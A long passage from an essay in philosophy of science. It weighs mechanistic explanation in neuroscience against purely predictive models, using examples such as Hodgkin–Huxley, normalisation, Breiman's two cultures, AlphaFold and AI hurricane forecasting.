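Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, turned the demand for parts into a requirement they call model-to-mechanism mapping, or 3M. A successful explanatory model in cognitive and systems neuroscience must meet two conditions:

(a) its variables correspond to components, activities, properties or organisational features of the mechanism that produces, maintains or underlies the phenomenon; and

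(b) the dependencies among these variables, which may be mathematical, correspond to causal relations among the mechanism's components, which may be quantifiable.

The circuit model of a patch of membrane meets both requirements. Its resistance and capacitance stand for features of the membrane, and the leak current in the real membrane depends on the voltage and the resistance, as it does in the model. The curve fitted to the same recording does not meet both, because its height and time constant each combine several properties of the membrane.

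It is less clear how much of a model has to match. Kaplan (2011), in *Explanation and description in computational neuroscience*, holds that a computational model explains to the extent that it describes the mechanism. Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, quotes a passage in which Kaplan asks only that at least one variable correspond to a component and at least one dependency to a causal relation. This requirement is very weak. A flexible curve fitted to recordings at many resistances, with resistance as an input, nearly meets it, even if the person who fitted the curve has no idea why resistance matters. In this form, 3M excludes only models that contain nothing about the inside of the system. Kaplan's phrase "to the extent" is then the main basis for telling better explanations from worse ones.

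A mapping is also worthless if the parts are imaginary. A slide rule multiplies correctly by sliding two logarithmic scales past each other, but most people don't multiply that way. Craver lists several marks of a real part. It has a stable set of properties, several independent techniques detect it, and experimenters can use it to change other things. It exists under the conditions that matter to the question, not only in a contrived experiment, and it makes a difference to the phenomenon. The sodium channel has all these marks. Biochemists have isolated it and determined its sequence, and physiologists have recorded the current through single channels. Blocking the channels with a drug prevents the rise of the spike, and injecting current into the cell makes the channels open.

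### Sketches, filler terms and how-possibly models

Few models describe a whole mechanism, and Craver accepts incomplete models, or mechanism sketches, as long as their gaps are visible. Filler terms such as "encode", "process" and "represent" can hide those gaps, because they name a job without describing what does it or how. Saying that the hippocampus enables people to remember events because it encodes them is like explaining a sleeping pill by its "dormitive virtue", or power to cause sleep, a comparison that Siegel and Craver make. A filler term does no harm if everyone treats it as a placeholder, or if a known process can replace it, as with "coding" in DNA. But once people forget that the term is provisional, they have only an illusion of understanding.

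"Channel" was once a filler term too. Craver quotes the physiologist Bertil Hille's recollection that, at Biophysical Society meetings between 1965 and 1973, prominent scientists routinely stood up and asked anyone who used the word to declare first that it had no mechanistic implications. The word stopped being a filler term as biologists found out what channels were made of and how they worked.

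A detailed model can also be wrong about the mechanism. A how-possibly model describes parts that would produce the phenomenon if they existed and were arranged in the right way, while a how-actually model describes the parts that do produce it. Povich points out that researchers improve a sketch by filling in what is missing, whereas a how-possibly model may need no changes, only evidence that it is correct.

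Povich's main example is JIM, an artificial neural network from the early 1990s that recognises objects by breaking them down into simple solid shapes such as cones and bricks. In 2006, Kenneth Hayworth and Irving Biederman, one of JIM's creators, looked for evidence that the brain does the same. They showed people pairs of line drawings while a scanner measured blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity. Some drawings lacked every other line and corner from each part of the object, and others lacked half of the parts. Sometimes the second drawing in a pair showed exactly what was missing from the first. A brain region usually responds less to a picture it treats as a repeat. In a region involved in object recognition, the response fell when the two drawings had the same parts but no lines in common, but not when they showed different parts of the same object. This suggests that the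 region represents parts rather than lines or whole objects.

The result supports one stage of JIM, though any other model that breaks objects into parts would also predict it. It does not support JIM's "fast enabling links", which carry signals at infinite speed and so could not exist in a brain. The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf, who considers JIM explanatory but not mechanistic, notes that the model cannot work without them. Povich replies that a part can be essential to running a model and still explain nothing. The links stand in for whatever in the brain ties an object's features together. This reply is reasonable, but it means that a model's success at its task is not evidence that any particular part of it matches a real part.

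### The argument from control

Craver defends the mechanist standard on practical grounds, arguing that knowing a mechanism gives more control than having a model that only reproduces the phenomenon. Someone who knows the mechanism of the spike knows what will prevent it, such as tetrodotoxin, the pufferfish poison that blocks sodium channels. That person can also work out how the spike will change if the axon is wider or has more channels, and what the membrane will do under a voltage clamp, an experimental condition that never occurs in nature. Two proposed mechanisms may give the same predictions for every normal spike but different predictions for these cases.

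Researchers can also use by-products to decide between mechanisms. When a sodium channel opens, the part that senses voltage produces a small movement of charge. This movement apparently plays no role in signalling, and someone who only wanted to reproduce spikes could ignore it, but every serious model of the voltage sensor has to account for it.

As indirect evidence, Craver cites Daniel Povinelli's experiments with chimpanzees that could use a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube. Povinelli gave them a tube with a small trap in the floor and put the peanut to one side of the trap. Three of seven chimpanzees learned to insert the stick at the end farther from the peanut. When Povinelli turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and harmless, they still did this. They had apparently learned a rule about where to put the stick without learning what the trap did.

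The experiment shows how a rule learned from a narrow range of cases can go wrong. A wider range might have produced a better rule, as with the curve fitted to the patch of membrane. Craver's argument therefore supports a difference of degree between fitted and mechanistic models. If a fitted model gave as much control as a mechanistic one, the argument would provide no reason to rank it lower. Craver's conclusion is milder than 3M, since he calls phenomenological models "at best shallow explanations", not failures to explain.

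### One equation for many neurons

Ross objects that some explanations in neuroscience succeed because they leave out the parts. In 1948 Hodgkin injected steady currents into crab neurons and sorted the cells into three classes by how they fired. Class I cells begin firing at a very low rate, which rises smoothly with the current. Class II cells start abruptly at a higher rate, which then changes little, and class III cells do not keep firing. Researchers have since found class I firing in crustacean motor neurons, in the rat hippocampus and in most neurons of the mammalian cortex. These cells are very different inside. Potassium channels alone come in over a hundred types, and a neuron typically has more than a dozen types of channel. Why do such different cells fire in the same way?

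The answer begins with a detailed model of each cell, similar to Hodgkin and Huxley's. Some of its variables change much faster than others, and modellers replace the fast ones with the values they quickly approach. This leaves two variables, the voltage and a slower recovery variable, which define a point in a plane. The point travels once around a loop with each spike. At low currents, it can stand still at two places on the loop, the resting state and the threshold for a spike. In class I cells, these two places move towards each other as the current increases, until they merge and disappear. The point then keeps going around the loop, so the cell fires repeatedly.

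In 1986 Bard Ermentrout and Nancy Kopell proved that all models that start firing in this way can be transformed into the same equation, which is valid near the current at which firing starts:

dθ/dt = (1 − cos θ) + (1 + cos θ) I

Here θ is an angle that shows how far the cell has moved around the loop, with the spike at 180 degrees. I now stands for the input to the cell rather than the total membrane current. It is in rescaled units and measured from the level at which firing starts, so it is negative below that level.

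If I is −0.01, θ stops changing at about −11 degrees, where the cell rests, and at about +11 degrees, which is the threshold. A push that takes θ past the threshold makes the cell spike, and after a smaller push the cell returns to rest. At I = 0 the two angles meet at zero. When I is positive, θ never stops, and solving the equation shows that one turn takes π/√I units of time. This is 31.4 units if I is 0.01 and 15.7 if I is 0.04, so four times the input doubles the firing rate. The rate is √I/π, which rises smoothly from zero, as Hodgkin observed in class I cells.

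The input comes from outside the cell, and θ describes the state of the whole cell. Neither symbol stands for a part of the cell, so Ross concludes that the model meets neither condition of 3M. Adding parts would make the model worse, because a model with a rat neuron's channels would no longer apply to a crab neuron. For Ross, the equation is only part of the explanation. The other part is the proof that models of very different cells reduce to it, which shows that the differences between the cells don't matter to this behaviour. Ross takes this idea from Robert Batterman, a philosopher of physics, who distinguishes asking why something happens in one system from asking why it happens in many different systems. Batterman calls the simple models that answer the second question minimal models.

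Kaplan and Craver had dismissed such shared patterns in 2011 as "merely suggestive". In their view, finding the same behaviour in other systems only adds to the list of things to explain. In later replies, mechanists are more accommodating. Kaplan argues in *Moving parts* that equations of this general type are compatible with mechanistic explanation because they describe the timing of activities in a mechanism. Siegel and Craver allow that a model can give an incomplete explanation by representing how a mechanism is organised without specifying its parts.

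These replies still don't identify a component for θ to stand for. Mechanists have a better answer, based on the assumptions of the proof. The proof applies to a cell only if its resting state and threshold merge in the way described, and not all cells meet this condition. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations for the squid axon, for instance, give class II firing. An experimenter can tell a cell's class from its firing, but has to know its currents to explain why it is in that class. Ross is right that what class I cells have in common can be explained without naming any of their channels, so 3M is false as a rule about the variables of every explanatory model. Ross's example is still compatible with a weaker rule, that an explanation must connect with the real parts of the system somewhere, even if only in the models from which the derivation starts.

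### Explaining a response by its efficiency

Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, raises a different objection, that some models explain what a neural response is for. The main example is the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Its simple cells respond to bars of light at a particular angle. In 1962 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel proposed that each simple cell adds up the signals from a row of input cells. But addition alone does not explain why a cell that prefers vertical bars responds considerably less to one when a horizontal bar is shown with it.

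David Heeger's normalisation model of 1992 accounts for this. It takes the excitation that a cell receives and divides it by a constant plus the total activity of the cells nearby. For a single pattern, the response then depends on contrast, the difference between the pattern's light and dark areas, in a way that physiologists often write as

R = Rmax cⁿ / (c50ⁿ + cⁿ)

where c is the contrast, Rmax is the greatest possible response, c50 is the contrast that produces half of it, and n sets how steep the curve is. Suppose Rmax is 100 spikes per second, c50 is 20 per cent and n is 2. Contrasts of 10, 20, 40 and 80 per cent then produce 20, 50, 80 and 94 spikes per second, so each doubling adds less at high contrast. Now add a horizontal pattern at 40 per cent contrast to a vertical one at 20 per cent. The horizontal pattern does not excite the cell, but it excites the cell's neighbours and so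 adds 0.16 to the bottom of the fraction. The response falls from 50 spikes per second to 17.

In 1994 Heeger and Matteo Carandini suggested that inhibitory inputs might carry out the division by opening extra channels in the membrane and lowering its resistance, so that the same current would change the voltage less. Later experiments counted against this, since blocking the inhibition with a drug did not abolish the effect of the second pattern. Other researchers found that the same equation described responses in the retina, the auditory cortex and the olfactory system of insects, and in studies of attention. Different mechanisms seem to carry out the division in different places. In 2012 Carandini and Heeger called normalisation a "canonical neural computation", a standard operation that the brain uses for many purposes, and proposed that it is widespread because of what it computes.

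Neighbouring points in a natural scene tend to look alike, so the neurons that respond to them tend to send similar signals. A bitmap image file is inefficient in the same way, because it stores every pixel separately, whereas a JPEG file uses the regularities in the image to take up much less space. In 2001 Odelia Schwartz and Eero Simoncelli showed in simulations that normalisation makes the responses of neurons in the early visual and auditory systems more independent. According to Chirimuuta, this is an efficient-coding explanation, because it accounts for the way neurons respond by showing that responding this way lets them transmit more information.

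The normalisation equation can be read as a sketch of a mechanism in which nearby cells suppress each other, so normalisation alone would not refute 3M. Chirimuuta therefore adds the Gabor model, which describes the region of the visual field that affects a simple cell as a patch of stripes fading out towards the edges. None of its parameters stands for a part of a neuron or circuit. A smaller patch locates a stimulus more precisely but measures how finely striped it is less precisely, and the Gabor function minimises the combined uncertainty. If the visual cortex had to encode only location, one would expect the patch to have a different shape. The explanation therefore answers a what-if question, as Woodward requires, although it does not describe a mechanism.

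Several mechanists have replied. Wajnerman Paz (2017), in *A mechanistic perspective on canonical neural computation*, argues that the usual interpretation of models like normalisation is already mechanistic. Kaplan, in *Neural Computation, Multiple Realizability, and the Prospects for Mechanistic Explanation*, argues that the variety of underlying circuits does not show that computational neuroscience has its own kind of explanation. Siegel and Craver's distinction fits the Gabor model better than either reply. They count evolution and development among the causes in an etiological explanation, as when natural selection explains why the kidney regulates the concentration of the blood. An efficient-coding explanation can likewise be understood as an account of why the cortex came to respond as it does. Chirimuuta also compares efficient coding with evolutionary explanations, and regards it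 as causal in Woodward's sense.

On this reading, the two sides largely agree. Efficiency can help explain why the visual cortex performs normalisation, but only a mechanism can explain how it does so. However, Chirimuuta's objection succeeds against Kaplan's broader claim that computational explanation is a type of mechanistic explanation.

But efficient-coding explanations also have to show why a response arose, not just how it could have. Chirimuuta lists six proposed functions for normalisation, including sharper tuning, greater sensitivity and less redundancy. Normalisation may serve all six without having arisen because of any of them. To show that efficiency is the cause, researchers need evidence that the response changes when the demands on it change. As evidence of this kind, Chirimuuta cites a 2001 study by Martin Wainwright and colleagues that links short-term adaptation in vision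 to the statistics of the images being seen. Such evidence is much harder to obtain for the longer history of the visual cortex.

### Whether more detail is always better

Critics also say mechanists must prefer the more detailed of any two models. Kaplan invited this criticism in 2011 by calling it "highly plausible" that, other things being equal, a more accurate and detailed model explains better. Chirimuuta calls this the "More Details the Better" assumption. Taken to its limit, it implies that the best explanation of the brain would be a complete copy of it.

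Chirimuuta acknowledges that mechanists allow simplified models, but objects to their reasons. Mechanists justify omissions by pointing to slow computers, missing data and limited human minds. Batterman and Ross hold that leaving something out can itself improve an explanation, even for someone with unlimited memory and computing power.

Craver denies being committed to the assumption. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver pointed out in correspondence that in 2006 he had already described ideally complete explanations as unwieldy. This does not answer Chirimuuta, because unwieldiness is a problem only for the people who use the explanation. Siegel and Craver go further and deny that a model explains more simply because it describes more of the mechanism. They attribute this position to a 2020 article by Craver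 and Kaplan, and say that 3M only separates models that provide some information about the mechanism from those that provide none.

The 2020 reply replaces "more details" with "more relevant details". Whether a detail is relevant depends on exactly what needs explaining, which is clearest when stated as a contrast. If the question is why an axon fires after a shock of 7 millivolts but not after one of 6, the sodium and potassium conductances matter, but the shape of the channel proteins does not, as long as the conductances stay the same. The shape is essential, however, for explaining why tetrodotoxin blocks the spike when some other molecule does not.

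This answers the charge but concedes much of Ross's argument. If the question is why rat and crab neurons both show class I firing, the details of their channels are irrelevant, because the neurons fire this way despite having different channels. Leaving those details out is then correct regardless of human limitations. Mechanists also need a way to find out which details are relevant, and a longer list of parts does not provide one. Experimenters can find out by changing one part at a time and watching what happens. For class I firing, Ermentrout and Kopell identified the relevant details with a proof that covers a whole family of models.

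## The case for judging models by prediction alone

Empiricists think a model only has to predict new observations correctly, while mechanists ask whether its parts match the parts of the system. The empiricist case combines three claims that need separate support. The boldest is that explanation is unnecessary because it adds nothing to a theory that already fits whatever can be observed. A more cautious claim is that explanation will follow from prediction, since researchers can use an accurate model to decide where to look. Some empiricists also hold that certain systems have no short explanation, so waiting for one wastes time.

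Whether science needs explanations depends on what science is for, and no experiment will settle that. The other two claims, that good prediction leads to explanation and that some systems have no short explanation, are factual and could turn out to be false. They also conflict when applied to the same system, because if it has no short explanation, predicting it well will not produce one.

### Van Fraassen on accepting a theory

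The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave empiricism its best-known modern form in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He argues that science aims at empirically adequate theories, meaning that everything they say about observable things and events is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* (2008) explains that a scientist who accepts a theory believes only that it is empirically adequate, and commits to working within it. The scientist can leave open whether the unobservable things it describes exist.

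"Observable" here means observable with the unaided senses. *Constructive Empiricism Now* (van Fraassen, 2001) compares the images seen through a microscope with rainbows, which crowds can see and cameras can record although there is no coloured arch in the sky. Van Fraassen holds that instruments produce new phenomena that theories must fit. A physiologist could therefore accept the theory of sodium channels by believing that it fits every trace a patch clamp will ever record, without believing that the channels exist. Both beliefs go beyond the evidence, since nobody will ever make every measurement. Van Fraassen prefers the belief about the traces because it is less risky, and he denies that someone who takes this risk might as well take the larger one.

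In *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, a chapter of his 1980 book, van Fraassen argues that simplicity and explanatory power are practical virtues, which give us reasons to use a theory but not to think it true. Van Fraassen (1980) defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and how good the answer is depends on who is asking and what they want to know. He reverses the flagpole example with a story about a man who builds a tower just high enough for its shadow to reach, at every sunset, the terrace where he first declared his love. Here the shadow can explain why the tower is so tall.

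Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon reply that if context alone decides which facts are relevant, anything can explain anything, but if van Fraassen restricts what counts as relevant, he admits that theories can have an objective virtue besides fitting the phenomena. The tower example supports them, because the explanation of the tower's height works only if the owner's plan caused it. An empiricist can respond that causes make a difference to what people observe. For example, people can push down a barometer's needle and see that this does not bring on a storm. But empirical adequacy covers only what actually happens. If nobody ever pushes the needle, a theory can be empirically adequate and still be wrong about what pushing it would have done.

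Van Fraassen thinks it is worthwhile for scientists to look for explanations, because a good explanation mostly consists of a simple, unified theory that is likely to be empirically adequate. Physicists who wanted to know why atoms emit only certain colours, the regularity that Balmer's formula describes, ended up with theories that fitted many more observations. This reverses the claim that explanation follows from prediction, since in his examples better predictions came from people who were looking for explanations.

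Empirical adequacy is also a much higher standard than a good score on held-out data. The curve fitted to the patch of membrane scored well on held-out data but failed under the drug, so it was never empirically adequate. The philosopher Gideon Rosen has objected that we cannot tell from current evidence whether a theory fits all phenomena or only all phenomena so far. This is a practical worry for a fitted model, because a test score covers only cases like those in the test.

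### Breiman's two cultures

The statistician Leo Breiman came to similar views through consulting work. *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) describes two cultures in statistics. Statisticians in the first assume a formula for how nature produced the data, often a weighted sum plus random noise, and estimate the weights. Those in the second treat nature's workings as unknown and look for any procedure that predicts well on held-out data. Breiman guessed that 98 per cent of statisticians belonged to the first culture.

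Breiman complained that statisticians' conclusions described their formulas rather than nature, and that the usual checks rarely caught a wrong formula. He once simulated data with seven input variables and a controlled amount of curvature, and standard tests did not reject a straight-line model until the curvature was extreme. Predicting held-out data is a stricter test. In the 1970s Breiman tried to predict Los Angeles ozone levels a day ahead from more than 450 weather variables, fitting his equations to five years of records and testing them on the next two. The equations gave too many false alarms, and he considered the project a failure.

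Testing predictions can show that a model's largest weights are on the wrong variables, as Breiman found with records on 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Logistic regression, a standard method in medicine that gives each variable a weight and turns the sum into a probability, misclassified 17.4 per cent of held-out patients. That is about 27 mistakes in 155, compared with 32 if everyone were predicted to survive. Its largest weights, relative to their uncertainty, were on variables 7 and 11. When Breiman kept only those two, the error rose to 22.9 per cent, worse than predicting survival for everyone.

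Breiman also used a random forest, which consists of many decision trees. Each tree sorts patients by a series of yes–no questions, and the forest predicts the outcome that most trees give. It made about 19 mistakes, or 12.3 per cent. To find which variables mattered, Breiman shuffled the values of one variable at a time among the patients and measured how much the error grew. Variables 12 and 17 stood out, and either one alone gave an error of 14.3 per cent. They were strongly correlated, so either could substitute for the other. With so few patients, the gap between the methods is only about eight people, but the forest clearly picked up information that the regression missed.

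The hepatitis study found two good predictors. Variable 12 is ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen, and variable 17 is albumin, a protein that the liver makes. Both are signs that the liver is failing, and draining the fluid does not repair it. In *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman’s “Statistical Modeling”*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2020) recalls being unhappy with Breiman's emphasis on prediction for a related reason, that it neglected models of the process that generates the data. Breiman's advice was "predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why", and the hepatitis study completed only the first step.

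Breiman's own findings also make it look difficult to infer a mechanism from the most accurate model. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables from 30, and he found that many of the resulting equations usually predict almost equally well while disagreeing about which variables matter. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. When he trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data from different random starting weights, he got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. He used such results to argue against trusting a single fitted formula, but they apply equally to the most accurate model, because models that imply different mechanisms may be about equally accurate.

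It is easy to satisfy people with a story about how a model works. Breiman tells of a money manager who picked stocks with large neural networks, then fitted simple trees to the networks' outputs to keep clients happy.

Breiman's criticism was narrower than his title suggests. In his reply to critics, he accepted that an assumed model is appropriate when the mechanism is known well enough to specify everything in the model except its parameters. The circuit model of a membrane meets that condition, unlike the salary regressions he complained about.

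### Chomsky and Norvig on language

In 2011 the linguist Noam Chomsky criticised researchers who model language statistically, saying they had invented a notion of success as "approximating unanalyzed data". He wanted principles that explain why languages are as they are. The computer scientist Peter Norvig replied in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. Norvig had spent about 14 years trying to make logical rules work before switching to probabilities.

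Norvig's best argument is that elegant rules can be wrong without anyone noticing. One example is the English spelling rule "I before E except after C". In a trillion words of text, always guessing IE over EI is right 79 per cent of the time. Adding the exception makes the rule sound better informed but lowers its accuracy to 75 per cent, because words such as "science" and "species" outnumber those such as "receive".

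Chomsky had also argued in 1957 that statistics could not distinguish "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical, from the same words in reverse order, because nobody had ever said either. Fernando Pereira later trained a model with word categories on newspaper text and found that it made the grammatical version 200,000 times more probable. Norvig used a cruder model, trained on books published before 1955 to exclude Chomsky's sentence, and still found the grammatical version about 10,000 times more probable. Chomsky was right, however, that a model using only a fixed number of preceding words cannot make "fiddles" agree with "she" when enough repetitions of "ever" separate them. Norvig accepts this but points out that it rules out only one family of statistical models.

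None of this shows that prediction is all one should want, and one of Norvig's own examples suggests otherwise. When the nine justices of the US Supreme Court meet, each shakes hands with every other. The number of handshakes for n justices can be given by the formula n(n − 1)/2 or by a table running from 0 justices to 9. Norvig regards these as the same theory, since they agree in every case the table covers, but he concedes that the formula is more useful if Congress adds a justice, because it gives the new total of 45 and the table has no entry for ten.

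An empiricist could fit a quadratic curve to the table, recover the formula exactly and also get 45. A more flexible curve through the same ten points could give almost any number. Knowing that every handshake joins two people justifies choosing the quadratic, and it also makes it possible to count the handshakes at a hockey match, where players shake hands only with the other team. If the data already cover every case of interest, the table is as good as the formula. Chomsky's principles were supposed to play the same role for language as pairing does for handshakes, but Norvig's examples suggest that several of them did not fit language use that had already been observed.

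### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the AI researcher Rich Sutton (2019) goes further and argues that human insight hinders progress in AI. He describes a recurring pattern in which researchers build their knowledge of a problem into a program. This helps for a while, but then progress stalls and a general method that uses far more computation overtakes it. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same happened in Go some 20 years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract.

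Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex", and that researchers should build in only methods for finding that complexity. His examples, which include computer chess, are evidence about how to make systems that perform well, but not about whether anyone can understand the finished system.

The Transmitter's essay applies the lesson to neural data. It argues that brain activity depends on too many variables for any experiment to control them all, so analyses of one tightly controlled task are unlikely to carry over to another. It also argues that there is no reason to expect neural data to be an exception to the trend in AI. Neural data may be an exception, though, because brain recordings are expensive and researchers disagree about what a good model of them should get right. A chess program, by contrast, can generate unlimited games, and the rules determine who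 won. The essay also predicts that large models will uncover principles of brain function, yet it approvingly quotes Sutton's advice to stop looking for simple ways to think about minds. If Sutton is right, those principles will have to concern something other than the contents of minds.

In *Direct Fit to Nature* (2020), Uri Hasson, Samuel Nastase and Ariel Goldstein argue that brains, like deep networks, adjust an enormous number of connections to fit an enormous number of examples. If the examples are dense enough, such a system can handle a new case by interpolating between similar cases it has already encountered, without discovering the rule behind the data. Someone learns to recognise faces, for instance, by seeing very many of them from many angles, and nothing in the result has to resemble a short description of a face. They compare this with evolution, which fits organisms to their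 surroundings without any understanding of those surroundings.

On their account, the short description is of the fitting process, which consists of the architecture, the goal of learning and the rule for changing connections. Similarly, a biologist can state natural selection in a sentence but cannot describe a kangaroo that briefly. This is the most defensible version of the claim that some systems have no short explanation, because it leaves room for a short explanation of how they were fitted. It remains a conjecture about brains. A network that performs well without a compact rule does not show that the brain's circuits lack one, and Ölveczky did find simple steps in the retina. People also cope with situations far from anything they have met, which interpolation alone does not obviously explain.

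### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold 2, a network that Google DeepMind introduced in 2020, predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence. DeepMind trained it on structures that experimenters had already worked out. The network compares the sequence with related ones from other organisms, because positions that tend to change together from species to species often touch in the folded protein.

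In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) treats AlphaFold as the most prominent case of accurate prediction without the explicit theories that scientists traditionally favour. A public database now holds predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. A chemist who needs a protein's shape to design a drug does not need an account of how it folds. But AlphaFold gives only the finished structure, not the route by which the chain reaches it, so a biologist who studies misfolding still has to explain how it happens.

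The Transmitter's essay cites AlphaFold as a precedent for neuroscience. The essay acknowledges that neuroscience differs in one important way, because many independent laboratories would first have to pool their recordings. Protein researchers had already been depositing structures in a shared archive since the 1970s.

### Hurricane forecasts

Weather forecasting is a stronger test because fitted models compete there with models built on known physics. Conventional forecasting models solve the long-known equations for moving air, heat and moisture step by step on a grid. They use fitted formulas for clouds and other processes too small for the grid, much as Hodgkin and Huxley combined Ohm's law with fitted curves.

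Google DeepMind's network contains no such equations. It takes the state of the atmosphere, outputs the state a few hours later, and repeats the step with its own output, for up to 15 days. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Michael Lowry, 2026) reports that the network's forecasts of hurricanes' tracks up to 6 September 2026 beat the official ones from the US National Hurricane Center by as much as 30 per cent at five days, but its forecasts of storm strength only matched the official ones. When Hurricane Isaias came in October, the two main conventional systems put its landfall too far west and at least a day late, while DeepMind's model predicted the time to within a few hours three days ahead (Lowry, 2026, *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*). James Franklin and Wallace Hogsett, who supplied these comparisons, are also co-authors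 of DeepMind's paper on the model, but the storms' paths are public and the model's lead has lasted two seasons.

DeepMind's researchers do not fully know why their weather model works so well. Forecasters had thought that predicting a storm's strength required a very fine grid, because the decisive processes happen close to the storm's centre. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that data at a spacing of 28 kilometres are enough, and calls the reason an "open research question". The company has released the model so that others can help find the answer. The release directly tests the claim that explanation follows from prediction, but so far no one has fully explained the model's success.

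The network does depend on physics, through its data. According to *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), the network's developers trained this type of network on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and then adjusted it using the starting conditions of the European forecasting centre's main model. Weather stations and satellites leave gaps, which the European centre fills by running a physics-based model forward a few hours, correcting the result towards the observations and repeating the process for decades of past weather. The estimates that fill these gaps therefore come partly from the model's equations. A live forecast also needs a complete starting state, which comes from the same kind of calculation. The training data also include records of nearly 5,000 storms, which experts compiled largely from satellite and aircraft observations.

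The hurricane model relies on physical theory, even though it makes its forecasts without solving any equations of motion. An empiricist can answer that the physics here is a way of cleaning data, and that enough observations would make it unnecessary. Researchers at the European centre have begun training networks on observations alone to test this.

The network's greater accuracy is a problem for both sides. It shows that deriving a phenomenon from known laws is not always the surest way to predict it. But meteorologists still understand hurricanes. They know that warm sea water supplies a storm's energy and that large-scale winds steer it. The most accurate model is no longer the best explanation, so accuracy cannot be what makes something an explanation.

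### Changed conditions

The most common objection to fitted models is that they fail when conditions change. The statistician David Cox, commenting on Breiman's paper, accepted that a purely empirical method may be best for short-term forecasts of floods or the economy. But much prediction concerns questions that the data address only indirectly. Cox's examples were the future course of a new brain disease, variant CJD, in Britain, and the effect on cancer rates of cutting medical X-rays by a tenth. He thought such predictions became more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process.

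Breiman agreed about these cases. When conditions changed, his general answer was to gather new data and build the next model from it. That works for credit scoring, where conditions drift and new cases keep arriving, but it doesn't help a government that has to decide about X-rays before anyone has tried the change.

In 2025 Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues retrained a machine-learning weather model after removing every hurricane of category 3 or above from its data. The model could not forecast category 5 storms from the weaker ones. When they removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, its forecasts were much better, apparently because the data still included similar storms from other basins. The empiricist can fairly say that conditions new to one place have often occurred elsewhere, and that broad enough data will include them, but no such data exist for a storm stronger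 than any on record.

Mechanistic models can also fail when conditions change. The fitted formulas for clouds in a conventional weather model could fail in a warmer climate, and the membrane circuit fails when the neuron spikes. Their advantage is that a modeller can often tell in advance which assumption a change will violate.

### Dependence on what was measured

A fitted model also reproduces the faults in its data, and a held-out test may not reveal them if the test data have the same faults. The European centre's AI model forecast hurricane tracks well, but Lowry reports that its forecasts of strength were worse than the historical average because it made storms far too weak. One likely cause is that reconstructions such as ERA5 smooth out the small region of violent wind around the eye, so a network scored against them gets high scores for forecasting storms that are too weak.

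Empiricists reply that better measurements fix this problem, and the record supports them. DeepMind had added the storm records, with their observed wind speeds, to its training data. In August 2026 the European centre introduced a statistical correction that cut the error in storm strength by a factor of three in its developers' tests on the 2025 storms. Neither remedy required a new theory of hurricanes, but both required someone to compare the reference data with an independent measurement and notice that the data were wrong.

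A lack of data on interventions is harder to remedy. The hepatitis records included no patients whom doctors had treated at random, so no method could have learned a treatment's effect from those records alone. An empiricist can again ask for more data, since the results of a randomised trial can be used to predict what happens to future patients. But trials test one treatment at a time, so somebody has to choose which treatments to test. A doctor who knows that liver failure causes fluid in the abdomen can rule out draining the fluid as a cure without running a trial.

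### Choosing what to predict

King observes that people choose a predictive model's starting problem, its form of input and output, and its measure of success. The model's accuracy cannot show that they chose well. Bradley Efron, another of Breiman's commentators, noted that the post office is happy with any method that reads handwritten addresses correctly, but that Peter Gregory, a Stanford medical researcher who had analysed the hepatitis data, also wanted to understand the disease.

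An empiricist can reply that mechanists too must choose which phenomenon to model, and that mechanists themselves say the relevant details depend on the question. Empiricists can also include anything users care about in the score. This is a good answer to the charge that empiricists ignore what matters, but it means that "judge models by prediction" is incomplete advice until someone specifies which predictions count.

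Which model did best in the hurricane season depended on the measure. DeepMind's model had the lowest errors for tracks. For strength, the best performer was a system that combines other models and corrects their biases as it goes. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, DeepMind's track forecasts were the most accurate overall but at first jumped erratically from one run to the next. The National Hurricane Center deliberately gives up some accuracy to avoid such jumps, because officials deciding whether to evacuate an island need a forecast that does not reverse itself every six hours.

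## Understanding as something a scientist can do

Whether a model is understood depends on who is using it, unlike how well it predicts or whether its parts match real parts. A physiologist and a first-year student can read the same Hodgkin–Huxley equations, but perhaps only the physiologist can say how a change in the membrane will affect the spike. Some philosophers conclude that understanding is an ability that people have and that models only help them acquire.

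### Consequences without calculation

Hempel regarded understanding as subjective and of little interest to the philosophy of science. In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, de Regt and Dieks (2003) treat it as central. They imagine an oracle that predicts every observation correctly but does not reveal how. They argue that it would not count as a scientific theory, because scientists also want to grasp how the predictions come about and get a feeling for what the theory implies in a particular situation.

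Their test borrows an idea from the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Richard Feynman. A theory T is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can "recognize qualitatively characteristic consequences of T without performing exact calculations". The context matters because what scientists can recognise depends on their training. Some need a picture while others can work from abstract equations, and later generations may easily understand a theory that baffled earlier ones.

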